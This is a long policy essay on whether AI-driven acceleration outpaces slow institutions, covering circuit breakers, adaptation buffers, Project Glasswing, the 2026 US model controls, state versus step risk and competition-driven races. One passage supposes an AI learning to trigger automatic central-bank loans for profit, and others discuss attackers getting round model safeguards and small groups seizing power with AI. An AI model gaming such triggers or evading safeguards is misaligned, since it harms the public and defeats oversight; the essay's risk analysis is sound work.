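Institutions work differently in an emergency and can get more done than usual. In 2023, officials worked through a weekend to rescue depositors, and in 2010, rival exchanges agreed within hours on which trades to cancel. The queue model treats capacity as fixed, so it probably makes institutions look more fragile than they are.

Improvising works best when people can undo the harm. An exchange can cancel a trade and a government can replace a lost deposit, but nobody can reverse a death from Covid. The victim of a cyberattack can restore deleted records only if it kept backups. Institutions' ability to improvise is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of financial or administrative chaos, but a poor reason to doubt predictions of a contagious engineered disease or a successful coup, where a late response may be useless.

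Emergency powers can speed up a response by letting a few people act without the usual consultation, but they do little for an institution that hasn't recognised an emergency. Britain's government spent most of the critical weeks of 2020 deciding whether drastic measures were necessary, and more legal power would not have helped it decide.

Emergency powers also become more dangerous the more often a government uses them. Suppose emergencies come at random, about once every two years, and each justifies two months of these powers. The country then spends about 8 per cent of its time under them. If emergencies came ten times as often, it would spend more than half its time under them. A leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would have many more opportunities, and people might stop seeing emergency rule as unusual.

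### Rules written in advance

An institution that will have no time to decide during a crisis can decide beforehand, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. American exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 and revised them in 2012. They now halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread. On 16 March, the index reached the limit one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and their industry advisers, so it was judging its own members' rules. The index still ended 16 March down 12 per cent, because the halt gave people time to think but could not address the pandemic behind the fall.

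In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. It halted the market on two of its first four days, according to MIT Sloan. Regulators then suspended it, saying it had done more harm than good (Lee and Shen, 2016, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*).

A badly chosen limit can help cause the event it is meant to prevent, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that price swings increase sharply as the market nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Economists disagree about whether this happened in China. But the American limit was too high to help in 2010 and China's was probably too low in 2016, so even experienced regulators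 can get such a rule wrong the first time, and they could correct it in these cases because the mistake was survivable.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a similar approach to fast bank runs. Central banks could arrange to lend automatically when a crisis meets certain conditions, which would remove the slowest step because no official would have to approve the loans within minutes. However, banks might take more risks if they knew help was certain, and an AI trying to make money might learn how to trigger the loans.

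Safe pauses are harder to find outside finance. Stopping share trading for 15 minutes does little harm, but stopping contact between people does a great deal, so a false alarm would be damaging. People who write rules also have to anticipate the kind of event the rules will apply to, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that most of the technologies of a compressed century may be ones nobody has yet imagined. General preparations avoid part of this problem. Stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens would help against many diseases, including ones that don't exist yet.

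### Officials with AI of their own

AI can speed up governments too, which is the most direct reply to concerns about unequal acceleration. It could watch for unusual patterns in disease reports or bank withdrawals, summarise thousands of pages of evidence and work out the likely effects of each policy option. Danielsson and Uthemann want financial authorities to have their own AI, because people could not follow a crisis that lasts minutes.

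In the queue model, AI could greatly shorten delays. Suppose a regulator receives 12 cases a year but can settle only ten, so its backlog keeps growing. If AI instantly did half the work on every case, the regulator could settle 20 a year, and the average case would take only six or seven weeks. But people would still have to do the other half, so the backlog would grow again once 20 cases a year arrived, however good the AI was at its half.

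Governments may also be slow to adopt such help. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that officials might not have advanced AI at a critical moment because of purchasing rules, worries about private data, or because they are unfamiliar with it or don't trust it. Governments could deal with many of these obstacles beforehand by simplifying rules and testing secure systems. A harder problem is that leaders may ignore good advice. As MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, officials could already listen to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared beliefs.

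The past cases suggest that reluctance to act early matters more than a shortage of information. The Federal Reserve's examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, and governments knew about Covid in February 2020. AI might have given them a clearer warning, but somebody would still have had to accept the downsides of acting before the danger was obvious to everyone. AI forecasts might make that easier if they had a good public record over several years. An unfamiliar system that gave its first dramatic warning in the middle of a crisis would probably be less persuasive.

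Leaders could avoid the delay by letting AI make the decision. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that competition will push them to do this. A general whose enemy uses AI to command its forces, or a chief executive whose rival uses AI to run its company, may feel unable to wait for human judgement and may end up approving whatever the AI recommends. The program that sold futures contracts in 2010 shows one danger of delegating decisions to fast software. It followed its instructions, but they didn't tell it to consider price, and there was no time to correct them.

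MacAskill and Moorhouse give further reasons why governments can't leave every decision to future AI. Some dangers may arrive before AI is good enough to deal with them. If a small group uses today's AI to seize power, it will also control later, more capable AI, so nobody else can use that AI to restore the balance. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, partly because people have to persuade each other, and better AI may not shorten that by much. Elected leaders usually serve for years, so a country may face a sudden crisis with whoever is already in office.

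Some agreements are also possible only before the parties know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. They could therefore promise now to share the benefits of advanced AI, whichever of them develops it first. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise, and even excellent AI advice could not restore the other country's bargaining position.

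## Whether delay lowers the danger

Governments and companies can try to give slow institutions more time by keeping a dangerous capability from most people for a while or by slowing AI development as a whole. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how much time it gains and what people do with it.

### The exposure window

A leading model usually gains a dangerous capability some time before most attackers can use it. The access lag is the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability, for example in an open-weight model. If defenders start preparing as soon as the capability appears, they are exposed for:

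exposure window = time defenders need − access lag

Suppose a hospital needs ten months to protect itself against a new kind of cyberattack, and criminals can use the attack after four. The hospital is exposed for six months. If criminals could not use the attack for at least ten months, the hospital would not be exposed.

The hospital's exposure would fall to four months if restriction lengthened the lag by two months, or if resilience shortened the preparation by two months. A hospital that learns to install updates faster will also be quicker next time, whereas a government that delays one model has to delay the next one too. But restriction protects every hospital at once, including those that haven't heard of the threat.

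Restriction helps the slowest organisations least. With a lag of four months, an organisation that needs three years to prepare is exposed for 32 months. Doubling the lag to eight months would cut the first hospital's exposure from six months to two, but the slow organisation's only from 32 months to 28.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the spread of AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They recommend nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a capability. Governments would track advanced chips, and companies would secure the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse.

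In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that even one attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks a lasting ban on access would fail, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A government can keep watching the largest training runs, since those will always need enormous computing clusters. A model that helps a novice attack a power grid may need such a cluster at first, but a high-end gaming chip is often enough within a couple of years.

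Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train. If the computation needed to match it falls threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, matching it four years later would cost about $1.2 million, even if computing gets no cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly fall, which would bring the cost down to about $77,000. Toner compares this trend to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

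Toner would instead treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast the capability, so it can be longer than the access lag. If a forecast led the hospital to start preparing three months before the capability appeared, its exposure would fall from six months to three without any restriction on AI.

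Toner also supports brief, targeted restrictions, such as keeping a new model private for months or even a year or two. Governments could use that time to train the operators of power and water systems and to plan for recovery from large cyberattacks. Companies could build the newest AI into defensive software before attackers get anything as good. She suggests preparing for pandemics by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She presents these measures as examples, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness.

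She thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models would soon be useful to novices. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in the summer of 2025, so defenders may have had more time than she feared.

Toner admits that her strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no lag. If several new threats, an economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis all arrived within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

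### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to an adaptation buffer. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to companies and nonprofits that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations. It said the aim was to give defenders "a head start".

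After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that this scan found 6,202 flaws that looked serious. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed over 90 per cent. If the rest are similar, the scan found more than 5,500 real and serious flaws.

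Fixing the flaws was much slower. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that developers had patched almost none of them and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures. The company had promised to publish more once the patches were widely installed. Waiting is sensible because details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well the programme is working.

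Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the limited release gained less time than it seemed to, because attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had. Mythos was the first model to complete an attack on one of the AI Security Institute's test networks, but an attack requires several skills besides finding flaws, so he could still be right.

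On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Counting from April, that implies a lag of about eight to 14 months. An organisation that needed two years from April to prepare would be exposed for ten to 16 months.

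Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme covered about 200 organisations. The programme can help protect many more than that, because one supplier's fix can protect all its customers. Anthropic thought a major attack on a typical partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. But customers have to install the fixes, and many are slow to do so.

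At least one rival has kept to Anthropic's timetable. By December, OpenAI had two models that, at least with their safeguards switched off, could break into a harder test network than the one Mythos broke into in April.

Anthropic now also relies on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, while most people use the model without its most dangerous functions. This arrangement works only as long as attackers can't get around the safeguards, and in early June Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had built safeguards that were robust enough.

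The limited release did little to prevent the attacks of autumn 2026, because the criminals behind them didn't need Mythos to exploit known weaknesses. It might still have prevented worse attacks, since Mythos can find new weaknesses.

### The case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an early paper on the subject, urged governments to help society adapt as well as trying to change what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan go further in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that adaptation should be the main defence because the public can already use models that are "at most a few months" behind the frontier. If so, restriction does little for an organisation that needs two years to prepare, since a three-month lag reduces its exposure only from 24 months to 21.

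Kapoor and Narayanan's figure is lower than Toner's couple of years and Anthropic's six to 12 months, but the three estimates measure different things. Toner's is for a model that runs on a personal computer, while Anthropic's is the time many rival companies need to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan count any model the public can use, including one on a company's own servers. The company can still refuse dangerous requests or close an account, so their figure probably understates how long some attackers have to wait.

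Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government trying to enforce nonproliferation would have to keep tightening it. Nuclear controls have needed treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent material, and its main techniques are public. A government that restricted the best closed models would soon have to restrict open ones too. It might then require a licence for each release, or stop researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

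As a precedent, they cite the US government's treatment of encryption software as a weapon. It limited exports, proposed that every product include a way for officials to read messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. This precedent is a good warning against restricting hacking tools that defenders also need, but a weaker argument for letting everyone have detailed help with dangerous biological viruses, because few people need that help to protect themselves.

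Their third objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which can fail suddenly. A new method that made powerful models cheap to train could make a restricted capability available to everyone at once. Defenders who had relied on the restriction might then be less prepared than if it had never existed. Suppose controls were expected to hold for three years, and the hospital put off its ten months of preparation until the third. If the controls failed after one year, the hospital would be exposed for the ten months it took to prepare. If it had started immediately, it would have been ready before they failed.

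Resilience spreads the work among many people. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They would also pay people who report flaws in a wide range of systems beyond technology companies' products. To prevent biological attacks, they would track dangerous materials and have trusted experts try to get past the controls to find gaps.

They admit that governments have neglected resilience work and call the American record "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the federal government finds difficult, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company, and the restriction can take effect in a day. Resilience may be the better policy, but their case for it is weaker in practice because it protects nobody until someone funds it and carries it out.

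The two sides disagree less about brief delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. The National Academies likewise expect controlled access, chip export controls and limits on distributing models to gain some time but not to last. Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation to last indefinitely, but Toner finds that many of its other supporters, when pressed, have in mind a delay of only a year or two.

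### The American controls of June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. As Just Security explains, it set up a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws, and it called for a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly have blocked any licensing system without a basis in law.

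The government soon used a different power, an export control directive. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models: Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and Fable 5, the public version (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access as well.

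Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a voluntary testing programme had in effect become compulsory approval, as its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

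By early August, the government had reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A company that doesn't know the standard can't design a model to meet it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and objects that the government acted only after Anthropic had released the models. It adds that Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, so the dispute is mostly about how they should block them.

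These events show that a government can restrict a closed model very quickly, but not that doing so made anyone safer. The withdrawal kept Fable 5 from possible attackers, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence. If a month's withdrawal lengthens the access lag by a month but also delays preparation by a month, the exposure window stays the same. OpenAI's limited release was better designed in this respect, because some defenders could use GPT-5.6 while most attackers waited.

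The controls also applied only to American companies. RANE warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win customers abroad. The controls did not cover open models, which attackers were using by the autumn.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that controls would escalate, and a voluntary order did turn into a forced withdrawal within days. But the government then approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations and lifted the export controls on it, and Anthropic has since released more capable models. This looks more like a series of improvised decisions than a steady expansion of government power. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls these decisions a "shadow AI policy".

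### Dangerous states and dangerous transitions

Some people want to delay AI by years rather than months. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

Whether a slower transition is safer depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk, a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it adds up over time. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and its size need not depend on how long the move takes.

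Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, because each year that countries keep them brings another chance of war. Switching on the first AI much more capable than people would be a transition risk. Misuse of AI has elements of both. The arrival of a new capability is a transition, and the exposure window that follows is a dangerous state that lasts until defenders are ready.

Faster progress reduces a state risk if it leads somewhere safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this mathematically for the risk that humanity destroys itself. In the model's simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The world has to pass through every level on the way to a safer one, so the total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Moving twice as fast halves the time at each level and so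 halves the total risk.

Stopping is the worst choice in this version, because disaster eventually becomes certain if the risk stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The simple version gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. A poor society accepts danger because it gains a lot from each extra bit of consumption. As it grows richer, it gains less from consuming more and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have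 proposed for pollution.

In one worked example, the yearly risk is now 0.1 per cent and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but an extra 1.1 per cent chance of disaster during the leap would cancel the gain.

### A tenfold speed-up

When the danger comes from the transition itself, moving faster shortens the dangerous period but may make each year of it more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent the effect on yearly risk with an exponent, ζ (zeta). If technology advances k times as fast and nothing else changes, the yearly risk becomes k^ζ times as high. The transition takes 1/k as long, so the total risk is multiplied by about k^(ζ − 1). A speed-up lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and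 raises it if ζ is above 1.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a transition would normally take 50 years and that AI shortens it to five.

| Length of transition | Yearly risk | Total risk | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.2 per cent | 9.5 per cent | (starting point) |
| 5 years | 0.2 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 0 |
| 5 years | 1 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 0.7 |
| 5 years | 2 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 1 |
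| 5 years | 4 per cent | 18 per cent | 1.3 |

A tenfold speed-up makes the transition safer only if the yearly risk rises less than tenfold. If it rises fivefold, the total risk falls by about half, and if it rises twentyfold, the total risk nearly doubles.

In Bostrom's urn of inventions, drawing balls faster doesn't change the chance of disaster if each ball has a fixed chance of being black and people will eventually draw the same balls anyway. This is the case where ζ equals 1. Going slowly helps only if people use the time between draws to prepare, or stop before reaching the worst balls.

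Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief speed-up can lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, if the government is already spending on safety and always spends the best amount. Part of the reason is that their model lets one safety measure cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases works this way because the same test can detect a leak from any laboratory, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

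Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of the paper that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes the paper to mean that people escape risk by outrunning it. But according to a passage it quotes, faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The safest speed may then have an upper limit, so showing that some growth is safer than none doesn't establish that growing ten times as fast is safer still.

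### Whether risk rises faster than speed

Nobody has measured ζ for technology as a whole or experienced progress at ten times the usual speed. The best evidence comes from particular kinds of work that have already sped up.

Several partners in Project Glasswing began finding bugs more than ten times as fast, but verifying and patching them didn't speed up nearly as much, so known but unfixed flaws piled up. This fits the National Academies' view that AI shortens attackers' work more easily than defenders'. If attackers' tools improved tenfold while repairs became only twice as fast, many more exploitable flaws would exist at any one time, and the yearly risk could well rise more than tenfold.

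Backlogs can have a similar effect. If arrivals at the regulator that can settle ten cases a year rise by 80 per cent, from five to nine a year, the number of unresolved cases increases ninefold. If the danger depends on that number, ζ is well above 1, at least for an institution near the limit of its capacity.

Other evidence suggests that delay would not lower the danger. The risk of an accidental nuclear war probably depends more on how many years the weapons stay on alert than on how fast laboratories work. Faster research could also bring vaccines and better detection of new diseases sooner. The NCSC judged that standard good practice can prevent nearly all AI-assisted attacks of the kind seen in the autumn. If so, an organisation that already follows it may face little extra risk from them, however frequent they become.

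Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reassuring results also depend on everything speeding up together, including the means of protection. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on their own schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the speed-up reduces a good chance of long-term survival to zero. This resembles the situation described in the amplification argument, since laws, elections and clinical trials don't run ten times as fast just because research does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best policy, though they cite researchers who think the real response to such risks is far from that. Governments' neglect of resilience suggests the same.

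The yearly risk from dangers that AI amplifies therefore seems more likely than not to rise faster than the speed of progress, at least until repairs and vaccines can keep up. The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity and much weaker elsewhere. It supports slowing dangerous capabilities more than slowing all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this, noting that encouraging vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

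### How long to wait

Delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year reduces the risk of the transition by more than the risk that waiting adds. Suppose that a transition made today has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, that preparation removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, and that waiting carries a 0.2 per cent risk a year. The first year of waiting then removes two percentage points of risk and adds about 0.2. The best delay is about ten years, by which time the risk of the transition has fallen to about 1 per cent and the total risk from waiting has reached about 2 per cent. If preparation removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, even the first year of waiting would increase the total risk.

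In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses models of this kind and mostly finds short delays best, often a few years or less. But he counts ordinary deaths from disease and ageing among the harms of waiting, and assumes that superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On those assumptions, an immediate launch would lengthen the average person's expected life even if it had a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone. He considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Someone whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe would accept a longer delay than he does.

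His advice on when to pause is useful even without those assumptions. He suggests moving quickly until the dangerous system exists and then pausing before wide deployment, because researchers learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. Anthropic followed the same order with its limited release of Mythos, and its partners could use the model to find out what they had to defend against.

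Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The systems that exist just before superintelligence might already help people make biological weapons or build swarms of armed drones. If governments stopped new development but left those systems in wide use, the pause would prolong that danger. It would reduce the risk only if people used the time to block the ways existing AI could cause mass harm.

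## Whether the outcome depends on human choices

Critics of the catastrophe argument often reply that AI's effects depend on human choices, because people build it, buy it and decide what to do with it. This reply can mean three things, only one of which makes a catastrophe less likely.

### What "it depends on us" can mean

"It depends on us" may mean that people are responsible for the outcome. If somebody uses AI to kill people, the killer is to blame, and perhaps so is the company that sold the AI. The phrase may also mean that people cause the outcome, since AI does nothing until people build it, switch it on and give it a task. Or it may mean that people control the outcome, so they could in practice choose differently and get a different result.

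The risk of a catastrophic attack can be very high even though human decisions would cause any such attack and the attackers would deserve the blame. If enough people are able to launch one, an attack becomes likely even though almost none of them ever would. Murders are also human choices, yet the number in a large country usually changes only modestly from one year to the next.

Human control over the outcome lowers the risk only to the extent that people are likely to use it. Suppose a law would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent, and the legislature has a 40 per cent chance of passing it. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 14 per cent. If the legislature could pass the law but certainly won't, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

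It can also be misleading to say that the outcome depends on "us", because people can each choose freely and still have no way to choose a different outcome as a group. During the run on Silicon Valley Bank, for example, each depositor could have left their money in the bank, but none could have stopped the run alone.

### Where people can step in

The best-known case that people have control is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes "a long causal chain" between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. A developer has to turn the model into a product, a hospital has to decide whether to buy it, an insurer whether to cover it, and a court may have to decide who pays for its mistakes. Each of them can change the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should worry less about how fast AI improves and put more effort into how they use it.

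A long series of checks offers a lot of protection if harm has to get past every one. If five independent checks each stop half of the dangerous uses, only about 3 per cent get through. But criminals can skip most of the checks, so the argument is strongest for harm from ordinary businesses and governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence against technological determinism is that people have predicted the technology much better than its social effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he got the direction of most social effects wrong, as he has acknowledged. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say had not happened when they wrote, while few expected chatbots to encourage some users' delusions.

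These examples are good evidence that a technology's design doesn't determine its social effects. They are much weaker evidence that people control those effects, because an outcome can be unpredictable without anyone having chosen it. For example, no company or government decided that chatbots should feed delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". The prescription may be excellent, but it lowers the risk only if people follow it.

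People have sometimes changed the rules around a technology and got a better result. In the 1850s, Chicago's grain traders began sorting wheat into a few standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought wheat from farmers and learned to mix good and poor grain so that the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to explain how they were losing money to a system that looked purely technical. Illinois put state officials in charge of inspection in 1871, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate the elevators.

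AI also sorts people and cases into simplified categories, for example when a government uses it to summarise thousands of public comments. Who benefits depends partly on who sets the categories and who can challenge them. AI would not automatically give a ruler perfect knowledge of what officials are doing, because officials who now exaggerate their statistics could learn to write reports that an AI will summarise favourably. However, Illinois took more than a decade to correct its grain trade, and a delay that long is tolerable for an unfair wheat price but not for an epidemic.

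In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders describe two ways a medical practice could use the same AI assistant. It could give a doctor more time to listen to patients, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives decide between these outcomes. They also point to Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built on existing public computers, using hydropower and properly licensed data. They take it as proof that a developer with different incentives can build a different kind of AI.

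They want governments to change those incentives by taxing AI companies' profits and redistributing the money, enforcing antitrust law, and making companies pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do. These reforms would affect who gains from AI, and stronger antitrust enforcement might make it harder for one company to become too powerful, but the reforms would do little to stop a small group from making a pathogen.

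Schneier and Sanders oppose pausing AI research, and think China's success with open-weight models shows that a pledge to scale back AI would be futile. They therefore think people have a lot of control over how society shares the gains from AI, but little over whether AI development slows down. Their doctor example suggests that competition makes slowing down difficult. A practice that gives its doctors more time with each patient may lose business to a cheaper one that fires most of its doctors. Managers are free to choose, but only one choice may keep them in business unless a law limits the number of patients per doctor everywhere.

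### Technology as an amplifier

The idea that technology amplifies human action is older than the current argument about AI. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) asked why projects that brought computers and the internet to poor communities so often disappointed their sponsors. He argued that technology multiplies what people already want to do and can do, rather than adding a fixed benefit wherever it is introduced.

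Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village. Each has 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity, using a computer with an internet connection. The academic would raise far more, thanks to education, confidence and well-connected friends. Mark Warschauer's research, which Toyama cites, similarly found that computers helped well-run schools with strong teachers, but did nothing for struggling schools or made them worse.

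Toyama's idea can be written as a product:

effect = power of the technology × people's capacity × people's intent

Intent is positive if people want to do good and negative if they want to do harm. If either capacity or intent is zero, the effect is also zero, however powerful the technology is.

Both sides of the argument about AI can use this formula. An optimist can point out that a powerful model does no harm if nobody wants to cause it. Motives were also a large part of Toyama's explanation for the disappointing projects. When a village got a computer, young men mostly used it for games, films and pornography, and few people studied for a better job. Similarly, most people with access to powerful AI will probably have no interest in weapons.

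A pessimist can reply that some people do want to do harm. Suppose a society's members do 990 units of good and 10 units of harm, and AI multiplies both by ten. The net benefit rises from 980 units to 9,800, but the harm rises from 10 to 100. If the society can't survive more than 50 units of harm, the extra good won't save it. Toyama makes a similar point about guns. Violence requires a person who intends it, as the gun lobby says, but guns make it easier to act on that intent.

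He also concluded that technology can't make up for an institution's lack of ability or will. This part of his theory supports the pessimist's view, because the institutions that respond to AI are often slow or unwilling to act, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors were with Silicon Valley Bank.

AI doesn't fit Toyama's theory perfectly, because it can supply some of the capacity itself. Toyama was writing about computers, televisions and mobile phones, whose users had to do the thinking themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that AI let novices outperform experts on some computer-based biology tasks. An AI agent could also write the farmer's appeal for donations and build a website for it, though it couldn't supply friends like the academic's. This would help the farmer, but it also means that a would-be attacker's lack of skill offers less protection than the theory suggests, so safety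 depends more on how few people intend harm.

### When competition makes the choice

Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to criticise other people's views. Its strongest form, which holds that machines develop by their own logic whatever people want, is easy to reject. A more plausible version is based on competition. People can invent many things and use them in many ways, but the countries and companies that adopt the most powerful technologies tend to defeat or outsell the rest. After enough competition, those technologies are everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to live without them.

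On this view, people have less choice when competition is stronger. Japan's rulers kept tight control of gun-making for more than two centuries, while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army and navy with Western weapons within a few decades. Its leaders chose to do this, but they had good reason to think the country would lose its independence if they refused.

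Rivals can agree to hold back despite competing with each other, but the agreement is much more likely to last if each can see what the other is doing. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

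### A race between two companies

A simple game shows why inspections matter. Two AI companies each choose whether to slow down for safety or race. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for the companies.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 each | Company 1, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

If its rival slows down, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Both companies cause the race and are responsible for it, but neither can end it alone.

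Now suppose that inspectors have a three-in-four chance of catching a company that races alone, and that if they do, its rival starts racing too, leaving each with 2. The average gain from racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2). That is less than the 3 each company gets if both slow down, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. With these numbers, an agreement holds as long as inspectors catch more than half of all violations.

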